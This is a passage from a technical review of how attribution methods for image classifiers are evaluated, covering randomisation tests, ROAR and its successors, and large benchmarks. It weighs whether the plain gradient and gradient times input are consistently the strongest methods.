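Papers from 2025 and 2026 use weight randomisation mainly to check new methods, and the results still depend on the similarity measure. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. On 100 ImageNet images, the maps from the trained network and a fully random one had a Pearson correlation of 0.278 and a cosine similarity of 0.357. The overlap between the regions they selected was only 0.042, where 1 means identical regions. All three values suggest that the maps depend on the trained weights, but reporting only the overlap would make the change look much larger. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

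*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a variant of the test that randomises ten randomly chosen layers instead of working down from the output. The score is one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation. This variant avoids relying only on the upper layers, but a map of pure noise would still get a nearly perfect score. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes the plain gradient in a test that randomises the last three layers of a VGG16. The paper acknowledges the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the result only as a complement to other evidence.

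### What a pass establishes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, and Rao and colleagues describe DiFull in the same way. A method can pass all of these tests and still produce useless maps. As an artificial example, suppose a method seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and displays the resulting noise as its map. New weights or shuffled labels would produce an unrelated map, so the method would pass both tests of Adebayo and colleagues with excellent scores. If it also set every disconnected pixel to zero, it would pass DiFull.

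A failure is more informative if the task and similarity measure are suitable, because a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned cannot help anyone find the network's faults. Binder and colleagues accept this use of the test but advise against using the similarity score to choose between methods that pass. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and the signed version of gradient times input all pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

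## Tests that remove features and train the model again

Removal tests work on ordinary photographs, without planted evidence. But replacing many pixels with grey produces images unlike any in the training data, so the network may misclassify them even if the remaining pixels contain enough information to classify them correctly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still present, and most of the first network's failure came from unfamiliar input.

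### How ROAR works

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on each altered training set.
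4. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution is judged to be. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They also included two controls that ignore the network, a random order and an edge filter, and a useful method should beat both.

They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 columns, only four of which contained information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative columns first, which they considered the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

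This check also shows a limit of ROAR. All 16 columns shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative columns to subtract that noise from the informative ones. The original model therefore relied on some columns that counted as unimportant. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative columns alone. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which can differ from what the original model used.

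### What ROAR found

With 90% of the pixels replaced, the retrained networks had the following accuracies, in per cent (lower is better):

| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
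| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Removing the features ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing features at random. SmoothGrad lowered it even less, with almost no change in accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.53% after random removal and 66.75% after removal by gradient, but only 11.09% after removal by squared SmoothGrad.

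Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradient on each noisy copy before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient across the copies, which equals the squared SmoothGrad score minus the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad score. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 5 on half the copies and −5 on the other half. SmoothGrad scores the pixel 0, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad both score it 25 because they measure how strongly the output responds to the pixel, regardless of direction.

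Taken at face value, the ROAR results contradict the claim for the plain gradient and ordinary SmoothGrad on photographs, but support it for two less common forms of smoothing, the squared and variance versions. Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input. Every method they tested uses gradients in some way, so the results cannot show that squared SmoothGrad beats LIME or occlusion. The plain gradient was also not always the best starting point for smoothing. On Birdsnap, the squared and variance versions of guided backpropagation brought accuracy down to about 5%.

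### The effect of signs and shapes

The gradient did poorly partly because ROAR ranked pixels by signed score, removing those with large positive scores first and those with large negative scores last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels by absolute value, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The finding that gradients are worse than random therefore applies to signed gradients, not to the absolute gradients that Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps.

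Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, where they kept only the highest-scored pixels and higher accuracy is better. With 10% of the pixels kept on Birdsnap, accuracy was 64.64% for SmoothGrad, 57.51% for the gradient, 55.32% for squared SmoothGrad and 37.24% for randomly chosen pixels. SmoothGrad, the worst method in the removal test, beat its squared version here by about 9 percentage points.

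Removing the top 90% of pixels by signed SmoothGrad score leaves the 10% with the lowest scores, which are mostly large negative ones. A model trained on those pixels reached 65.02% accuracy, about the same as one trained on the 10% with the highest scores. Pixels at both ends of the ranking were informative, so the size of a SmoothGrad score mattered much more than its sign.

The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random ways of removing half of each image in CUB-200, another bird dataset. Retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither method uses information about the network. Scattered removal lowers accuracy less because each missing pixel usually has a surviving neighbour of similar colour.

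Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Even without added blur, differences in the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

The correlation with smoothness weakens the case for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Part of their lead may therefore come from the shape of the removed area. The lead may still be deserved, however, since a network may rely on the whole object.

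### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute gradient, which avoids the problem with signs. They trained one network on images that kept only the top-ranked share $k$ of the pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked share. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

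A positive value means that pixels with large gradients are more informative about the label than pixels with small ones. A random ranking scores 0 on average.

For fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest.

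Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it, changed the outcome. DiffROAR was then positive on all four datasets and grew as larger alterations were allowed during training. The gradient can therefore rank pixels well on one network and badly on another of the same design trained on the same photographs. A developer can choose adversarial training for a new model, but that does not help explain an ordinary network already in use.

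### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image consists of two squares stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions.

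The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both squares, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image can also highlight places where the evidence appears in other images, and they call this effect feature leakage.

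They analysed a simpler dataset mathematically. In its simplest form, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label. The other nine are 0. They proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer, when it separates the classes by the widest possible margin, can have equally large gradients at all five positions where the label could appear and zero gradients at the other five. The networks they trained on this data behaved the same way.

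The problem appears even in a model that outputs the sum of its first five inputs. If the third input is 1 and the rest are 0, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five, which correctly measures sensitivity because increasing any of them would raise the sum. But only the third input contributed to this prediction, and gradient times input correctly gives 1 to that input and 0 to the others. This advantage may not carry over to BlockMNIST images, because the lines in the uninformative pattern are not black and can receive non-zero scores.

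### Labels hidden in the removed area

Even a perfect attribution can score badly on ROAR. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If an attribution identifies the object exactly, removing the object leaves a grey patch in its place. A retrained network can read the label from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score.

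Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on the outlines of the removed areas alone, without any pixel values. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images.

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the removed area by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings of explanation methods from removing the highest-scored pixels first and from removing the lowest-scored first had a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, so they dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an hour to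 33 seconds.

All eight methods in their study were versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, so it does not rank the plain gradient or gradient times input. ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### The sign problem

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) give the main defence of the methods that failed ROAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. They argue that ROAR leaves pixels with negative scores in the image, and that these pixels reveal the label.

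Cai and colleagues prove that features with negative scores can become more informative after ROAR removes other features, even when the attributions are correct. For example, a vertical stroke can appear in both 1s and 7s. In a 1, the stroke supports the correct class, so it gets a positive score and ROAR removes it. In a 7, the same stroke is evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and stays. The stroke alone could not separate the two digits before removal, but now it appears only in 7s, and a retrained network can use it to recognise them.

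A feature can also get a negative score even though it raises the logit of the correct class. If it adds 1 to that logit and 2 to each of the others, the probability of the correct class falls.

They propose keeping the highest-scored pixels instead. KEAR (keep and retrain) trains a new network on the kept pixels, as Hooker and colleagues had done in their reverse test. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) saves time by continuing to train the original network on a fifth of the data. An even faster version adjusts only the final layer, so the tested network stays closer to the one being explained.

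With 90% of the pixels replaced, ROAR and KEAR gave these accuracies:

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| KEAR (higher is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
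| KEAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| KEAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

On STL10, which contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10, all three methods again did worse than random under ROAR. Under KEAR, Integrated Gradients came first and the plain gradient last on every dataset, although on CIFAR-10 Integrated Gradients led SmoothGrad by less than the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning gave the same order, with a clearer gap on CIFAR-10.

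### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined two tests of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and SwinT, a transformer, adjusting only the final layer in each test. The keep test replaces the pixels with the lowest signed scores, and the removal test replaces those with the largest absolute scores. The overall score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better. The table also gives the accuracies with 40% of the pixels replaced. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds random noise to the points along the path.

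| Method | ResNet50: overall | ResNet50: keep | ResNet50: remove | SwinT: overall | SwinT: keep | SwinT: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 43.27 | 43.27 | 0 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradient | 2.84 | 36.37 | 32.74 | −5.02 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 33.99 | 22.64 | 14.43 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 46.20 | 29.21 | 2.14 | 55.90 | 53.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 51.89 | 25.72 | 3.31 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
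| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 51.13 | 25.17 | 15.59 | 67.75 | 50.36 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 57.55 | 22.26 | 30.05 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

Overall, the plain gradient came last on both networks. Gradient times input was fourth of six on one and fifth on the other, and never came close to the best method. Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but fell almost to the random level on SwinT. So even if the criticism of ROAR is right, the claim that gradient and gradient times input are consistently the strongest methods still fails.

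In the removal test with 40% of pixels replaced, SmoothGrad was the best method on SwinT and nearly the best on ResNet50, but in the keep test it did worse than random on both. A positive gradient means that making a pixel brighter would help the class, not that its present brightness helps. Keeping pixels by signed score therefore favors methods that measure contribution, while methods that measure sensitivity, such as SmoothGrad, can also do well when pixels are removed by absolute score.

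### When effects cancel out

Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure of Integrated Gradients on SwinT. One is that saturation may cover most of the path from the baseline, so that the average gradient resembles the gradient at the image. This would explain why Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored about the same. The other is that the effects of interacting features may cancel out. They illustrate the cancellation with

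$$f(a,b) = (a-b)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 2(a-b), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = -2(a-b)$$

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path between them, a and b are always equal, so both derivatives are zero and Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0. Yet setting either feature alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

The gradient, gradient times input and the Shapley value also give 0 here. The Shapley value is 0 because adding a to the baseline raises the output by 1 if b is absent and lowers it by 1 if b is present, and these changes average to 0.

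Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths and credit this averaging for the success of smoothed Integrated Gradients. In their example, however, averaging does not help. A path that changes a first gives scores of 1 and −1, and a path that changes b first gives −1 and 1, so the average is again 0. Random noise around the straight path also gives an expected score of 0. The success of smoothed Integrated Gradients on SwinT therefore needs another explanation. It may come from averaging out noisy gradients, since SmoothGrad also beat Integrated Gradients there. Squared SmoothGrad does detect both features in the example, because squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected score is $8\sigma^2$ for each feature.

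### How far to trust the keep tests

The argument about signs is sound and does not depend on which method is best. The case for the new tests, KEAR and KAFT, is weaker because it assumes a ranking of methods that the tests are supposed to check. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, because of the theory behind each method. They counted it as evidence for the tests when the results matched that order. When Integrated Gradients failed on SwinT, they looked for faults in the method and not in the test.

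The test also favours Integrated Gradients because it replaces pixels with the same baseline value that the method uses. On MNIST with a black baseline, the method's non-zero scores all fall on the digit's strokes. Keeping those pixels can leave the digit legible even if the scores describe the network poorly.

A control that depends on the image but not the network would show how large this effect is, but Cai and colleagues compared the methods only with a random order. In the keep test by Hooker and colleagues, the edge filter reached 44.81% on Birdsnap, against 37.24% for random pixels. The shape of the kept area can also reveal the label, as Rong and colleagues found for removed areas. This leak makes a method look worse in a removal test and better in a keep test.

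A fairer way to check a test is to use attributions whose correct order is known in advance. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) produces these by adding random changes to an attribution method to make progressively worse versions of it. Its test fine-tunes the network once, on images with random parts missing, and uses that network to evaluate every method. The fine-tuning doesn't use the attributions, so the network cannot learn to infer labels from their shapes. The test then removes a random selection of the highlighted pixels, never more than the share missing during fine-tuning.

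On images, time series and text, this test recovered the known order better than earlier tests, including ROAR. Zheng and colleagues also found that ordinary feature removal without fine-tuning sometimes scored random attributions above those that matched the correct answer. Their check shows that the test can detect a damaged version of a method, but not that it can rank the gradient against Integrated Gradients, two methods that measure different things.

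## Large image benchmarks: how the ranking moves with dataset, network and metric

Cai and colleagues found different rankings for two networks trained on the same photographs. Larger benchmarks repeat such comparisons over many datasets, networks and metrics, so they test most directly whether the two methods are consistently the strongest. In these benchmarks, the plain gradient ranks anywhere from first to last, and gradient times input ranks anywhere from first of eight methods to fifteenth of seventeen.

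### Eleven methods on three networks

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on three image networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The images came from ImageNet and ten medical datasets, with up to 5,000 from each. They kept only images that the network classified correctly. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and five variants of Integrated Gradients, but not gradient times input.

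They used six metrics:

- Insertion reveals the highest-scored pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers.
- Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first and measures how quickly confidence falls.
- PIC starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scored regions first and tracks the network's confidence.
- AIC does the same but tracks whether the network classifies the image correctly.
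- Infidelity adds random noise to the image and measures how badly the attribution predicts the change in output.
- The stability metric, which they call sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution after a small change to the image.

For each network and dataset, they ranked the methods on every metric and averaged the six ranks. With 11 methods, an average of 6 is the middle, and lower is better. Their summary table gives these averages:

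| Images (number of datasets) | Gradient: ResNet-50 | Gradient: ViT-Base | Gradient: CLIP | SmoothGrad: ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad: ViT-Base | SmoothGrad: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1) | 8.50 | 7.00 | 5.83 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.83 |
| CT (3) | 4.83 | 5.44 | 4.50 | 5.78 | 7.33 | 7.56 |
| Ophthalmology (2) | 4.25 | 6.00 | 6.75 | 2.33 | 7.58 | 5.00 |
| Microscopy (3) | 4.17 | 6.17 | 5.67 | 4.17 | 6.61 | 5.56 |
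| Dermatology (1) | 6.33 | 4.50 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 6.17 |
| Ultrasound (1) | 3.83 | 6.00 | 5.67 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 7.67 |
| Overall place, as published | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, but 11th on ViT-Base and 7th on CLIP. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The published ranks for these two transformers skip some numbers and run up to 12, although there are only 11 methods. If every dataset counts equally, SmoothGrad is 10th on ViT-Base and 6th on CLIP, and the plain gradient is 4th on both. By that count, the plain gradient's rank varies less across networks than SmoothGrad's, but it doesn't rank first on any of the three.

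In Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet tests on ViT-Base, a transformer, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did better than the plain gradient on insertion (0.406 against 0.257), deletion (0.142 against 0.163, where lower is better) and PIC (0.623 against 0.546). It did worse on stability, where it was the worst of the 11 methods on all three networks. These scores do not support the paper's suggestion that such averaging cleans up the gradients of convolutional networks and damages those of transformers. Cai and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad did much better than the plain gradient on SwinT, another transformer.

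The paper attributes the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, on the grounds that both have the same design. But the versions it lists for ImageNet include a ViT with 16-pixel patches and a CLIP with 32-pixel patches, so design may account for some of the differences.

### Averaging over datasets or over domains

An overall place also depends on how much weight each dataset gets. With the eleven datasets weighted equally, the plain gradient's average rank on ResNet-50 is

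$$\frac{8.50 + 3(4.83) + 2(4.25) + 3(4.17) + 6.33 + 3.83}{11} \approx 4.92$$

which puts it second, behind SmoothGrad at 4.58. With the six domains weighted equally, it is

$$\frac{8.50 + 4.83 + 4.25 + 4.17 + 6.33 + 3.83}{6} \approx 5.32$$

which puts it fourth, behind SmoothGrad (4.69), occlusion (4.95) and Grad-CAM (4.99). The gradient drops two places because ImageNet, where it did badly, now counts for a sixth of the average and not an eleventh.

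Neither weighting is clearly right. The three CT datasets show abdominal scans from three directions, so counting them separately counts one kind of image three times. Weighting by domain avoids this, but then ultrasound, a single dataset of 156 test images, counts as much as three microscopy datasets together. Someone who works only with medical images could reasonably leave out ImageNet, which puts the plain gradient first on ResNet-50, with an average of 4.57 against 4.59 for SmoothGrad.

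### Two sets of figures in one paper

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists each method's score on each metric, and its average ranks differ from those in the summary table. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, the average rank is 9.50 on ImageNet and 5.50 on ultrasound in the supplement, but 8.50 and 3.83 in the summary table. Ranking the listed scores by hand confirms both of the supplement's figures.

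These differences change the order of the methods. On ultrasound, the plain gradient ranks first in the summary table but fourth in the supplement, behind occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions. Kowsar and colleagues included that variant as a lower bound that useful methods should beat. On ImageNet, the plain gradient ranks last of 11 methods, again behind the random variant.

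Combining the two sets of figures with the two weightings gives four rankings for ResNet-50:

| Method | Summary table, datasets equal | Summary table, domains equal | Supplement, datasets equal | Supplement, domains equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.58 (1st) | 4.69 (1st) | 5.73 (3rd) | 5.69 (3rd) |
| Gradient | 4.92 (2nd) | 5.32 (4th) | 5.79 (4th) | 6.12 (7th) |
| Occlusion | 5.18 (3rd) | 4.95 (2nd) | 5.70 (1st) | 5.27 (1st) |
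| Grad-CAM | 5.39 (4th) | 4.99 (3rd) | 6.64 (11th) | 6.35 (9th) |

In the supplement, the top four methods are within 0.1 of each other when datasets are weighted equally, so their order means little. SmoothGrad also drops from first to fifth on ImageNet with CLIP, where its average rank worsens from 2.83 to 5.50, although the paper's selection guide recommends it for that case.

In both sets of figures, the plain gradient has the best average rank over the ten medical datasets with ResNet-50. In the supplement, it averages 5.42, followed by occlusion at 5.74. This lead of 0.32 is small, since the gradient's average has a standard error of about 0.35 across the datasets. On two of the ten, retinal photographs and tissue cells, the network put nearly every image in the same class, so there was little behaviour to explain.

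Part of occlusion's success on ResNet-50 is also doubtful. Its stability score was zero on eight of the eleven datasets, so a small change to the image did not alter the attribution. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's lack of randomness. But a method without randomness can still give different scores for different images, and occlusion scored 0.467 on ViT-Base.

### How the metrics split

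Even on a single dataset and network, the six metrics disagree. These are the ranks on ImageNet with ResNet-50, from the supplement's scores:

| Metric | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Deletion | 10 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| PIC | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AIC | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Infidelity | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stability | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
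| Average | 9.50 | 4.83 | 4.50 | 3.83 |

The plain gradient did badly on every metric. The ranks of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM depended heavily on the metric, ranging from first or second to last. Guided backpropagation had the best average rank of all 11 methods, although it didn't come first on any metric. Averaging ranks can favour a method that never does badly over one that is best at what a particular user needs.

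PIC and AIC have identical scores, to three decimals, for every method and dataset. They should differ, because PIC tracks confidence and AIC tracks correct classification, so the software probably computed the same quantity twice. Counting it once raises the averages of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to 5.2 each, and guided backpropagation still leads at 3.8.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, all 11 methods scored between 0.497 and 0.501 on PIC, but in a ranking the gap between best and worst counts as much as a gap of 0.35 on ImageNet.

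The ImageNet results for the two transformers show how noisy the ranks are. Neither network uses ReLUs, so guided backpropagation should return the plain gradient, and the two methods do have identical insertion, deletion and PIC scores on both networks. On CLIP, however, their infidelity scores were 0.139 and 0.143. This difference, which random noise can explain, put one method fifth and the other in a tie for seventh. In the summary table, the two methods have average ranks of 5.83 and 7.50, although they appear to be the same attribution.

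The gradient probably ranked tenth on infidelity because Kowsar and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. For the model f = 3a + b, raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4, which the gradient (3, 1) predicts exactly. Rescaling turns the gradient into (1, 0), which predicts a rise of only 0.1. Two studies that use the same network, images and methods can therefore get different infidelity rankings if they scale the maps differently.

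### LATEC: seventeen methods and twenty metrics

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, LATEC, which covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. Its image datasets are ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite photographs. It also covers three-dimensional medical scans, called volumes, and point clouds, which describe an object's shape by a set of points. For each type of data, LATEC uses two convolutional or similar networks and one transformer.

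Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability (which the paper calls robustness) and three measure complexity. The table gives each method's average rank and, in brackets, its place among 17 methods, or 14 for point clouds:

| Data and criterion | Gradient | Gradient times input | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, faithfulness | 10.7 (14th) | 7.1 (3rd) | 5.9 (2nd) |
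| Images, stability | 5.5 (2nd) | 9.8 (12th) | 4.2 (1st) |
| Images, complexity | 12.3 (12th) | 4.3 (4th) | 17.0 (17th) |
| Volumes, faithfulness | 10.2 (13th) | 5.8 (1st) | 7.0 (4th) |
| Volumes, stability | 5.7 (3rd) | 10.8 (13th) | 5.3 (2nd) |
| Volumes, complexity | 14.3 (15th) | 5.3 (6th) | 7.0 (7th) |
| Point clouds, faithfulness | 7.9 (7th) | 6.7 (4th) | 8.0 (8th) |
| Point clouds, stability | 6.7 (5th) | 8.8 (9th) | 7.5 (8th) |
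| Point clouds, complexity | 8.0 (7th) | 2.0 (2nd) | 10.3 (11th) |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it does well on both faithfulness and stability. A SHAP version of DeepLIFT did slightly better on faithfulness for images, with an average rank of 4.8.

On images, the gradient ranks near the bottom for faithfulness and near the top for stability, while gradient times input ranks near the top for faithfulness and in the lower half for stability. The contrast is similar for volumes and weaker for point clouds. Neither method is among the best on both criteria for any of the three data types.

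The gap in stability between the gradient and gradient times input depends on how many similar metrics the benchmark includes. Three of the six stability metrics measure relative change in closely related ways. On images, the gradient ranked third on all three and gradient times input ranked 14th, but gradient times input ranked ahead of the gradient on each of the other three metrics. If the three related metrics counted as one, the average ranks would be 6.75 for the gradient and 7.75 for gradient times input, a gap of 1 instead of more than 4.

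Gradient times input also ranks differently across the faithfulness metrics. It came third on Faithfulness Correlation and 14th on Faithfulness Estimate, even though both metrics turn pixels black and correlate the change in output with the attribution scores. On ROAD, the removal test by Rong and colleagues, it came 15th.

### How often the metrics agree

Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same criterion agree on a method's rank more than they would by chance. On images, averaged over all criteria, the metrics agreed significantly in 68% of cases for the gradient and 26% for gradient times input.

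These averages include complexity, on which the metrics agreed in every case for every method. For faithfulness alone, they agreed significantly on the gradient in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and on gradient times input in two. For stability, they agreed significantly on the gradient in five combinations and on gradient times input in none. A researcher who tests gradient times input with only one or two metrics could therefore get very different results depending on which metrics they choose.

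Agreement between metrics does not mean a method is good. Kernel SHAP had the highest agreement, at 89%, but its average rank for faithfulness was 14.3 of 17. The metrics agree on the plain gradient partly because most of them rank it in the lower half for faithfulness.

### Settings that affect LATEC's ranking

LATEC did not test LIME and Kernel SHAP fairly. Klein and colleagues divided images into 16-by-16-pixel patches, or 196 patches for a 224-by-224-pixel image, and had each method estimate all 196 patch scores from only 10 altered copies of the image. Ten outputs cannot determine 196 separate effects, so the plain gradient's lead over both methods in faithfulness is weak evidence that it describes image networks better.

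Klein and colleagues also kept only positive scores, because some of the competing methods produce no negative ones, and this may have lowered the gradient's results. A negative gradient marks a pixel that would raise the output if it became darker, and the network may respond to that pixel just as strongly as to one with a positive gradient. Smilkov and colleagues had found that absolute gradients give clearer maps on ImageNet.

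LATEC's main ranking leaves out SmoothGrad. In a separate experiment, Klein and colleagues applied its averaging over noisy inputs to gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and the SHAP version of DeepLIFT. The average faithfulness score changed by less than 0.01 for four of these methods and by 0.08 for DeepLIFT. They concluded that SmoothGrad brings no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found large gains for its squared and variance versions. But Klein and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad in its usual form, which averages the plain gradient. On ImageNet, Kowsar and colleagues found that smoothing the plain gradient improved insertion scores on all three networks.

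### Averaging scores before or after ranking

Kowsar and colleagues rank the methods on each dataset and then average the ranks. For its main table, LATEC averages the scores over datasets and networks and then ranks the methods on each metric. The two procedures can put different methods first. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three datasets, and method B scores 0.5 on all three. A has the higher average score, 0.57 against 0.50, but B has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67, because it scores higher on two of the three datasets.

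The ranking procedure seems to matter a great deal for gradient times input. In LATEC's main table, it comes third of 17 for faithfulness on images. When Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately for each type of network, it comes 10th of 14 on convolutional networks and ties for ninth of 17 on transformers. A method that is third overall would normally rank higher on at least one of the two. Gradient times input probably has a few high scores that lift its average, while it ranks in the middle on most individual combinations. The plain gradient stays in the lower half under either procedure, and Expected Gradients comes first on both types of network.

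Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks. Expected Gradients is an example, with an average faithfulness rank of 6 on ImageNet, 6 on retinal scans and 5 on satellite photographs. On the same datasets, the gradient averaged 8, 12 and 9, and gradient times input averaged 10, 8 and 8. The gradient ranked ahead of gradient times input on ImageNet and behind it on the other two datasets. The standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.8 ranks, so only the gap on retinal scans is clearly larger than the noise.

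### Whether a ranking carries over

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested this question directly with a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They compared eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite photographs, food, scenes and ImageNet). Each of the 26 test cases combines a dataset, a network and an order of pixel removal, either highest-scored first or lowest-scored first.

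They then measured the rank correlation between cases and called it strong above 0.8:

| What changes between the two cases | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict. With eight methods, moving one method from first to fifth lowers the correlation to 0.76. Most of these rankings may therefore still partly agree. But a method that drops from first to fifth is not consistently the strongest, so the threshold suits the claim well.

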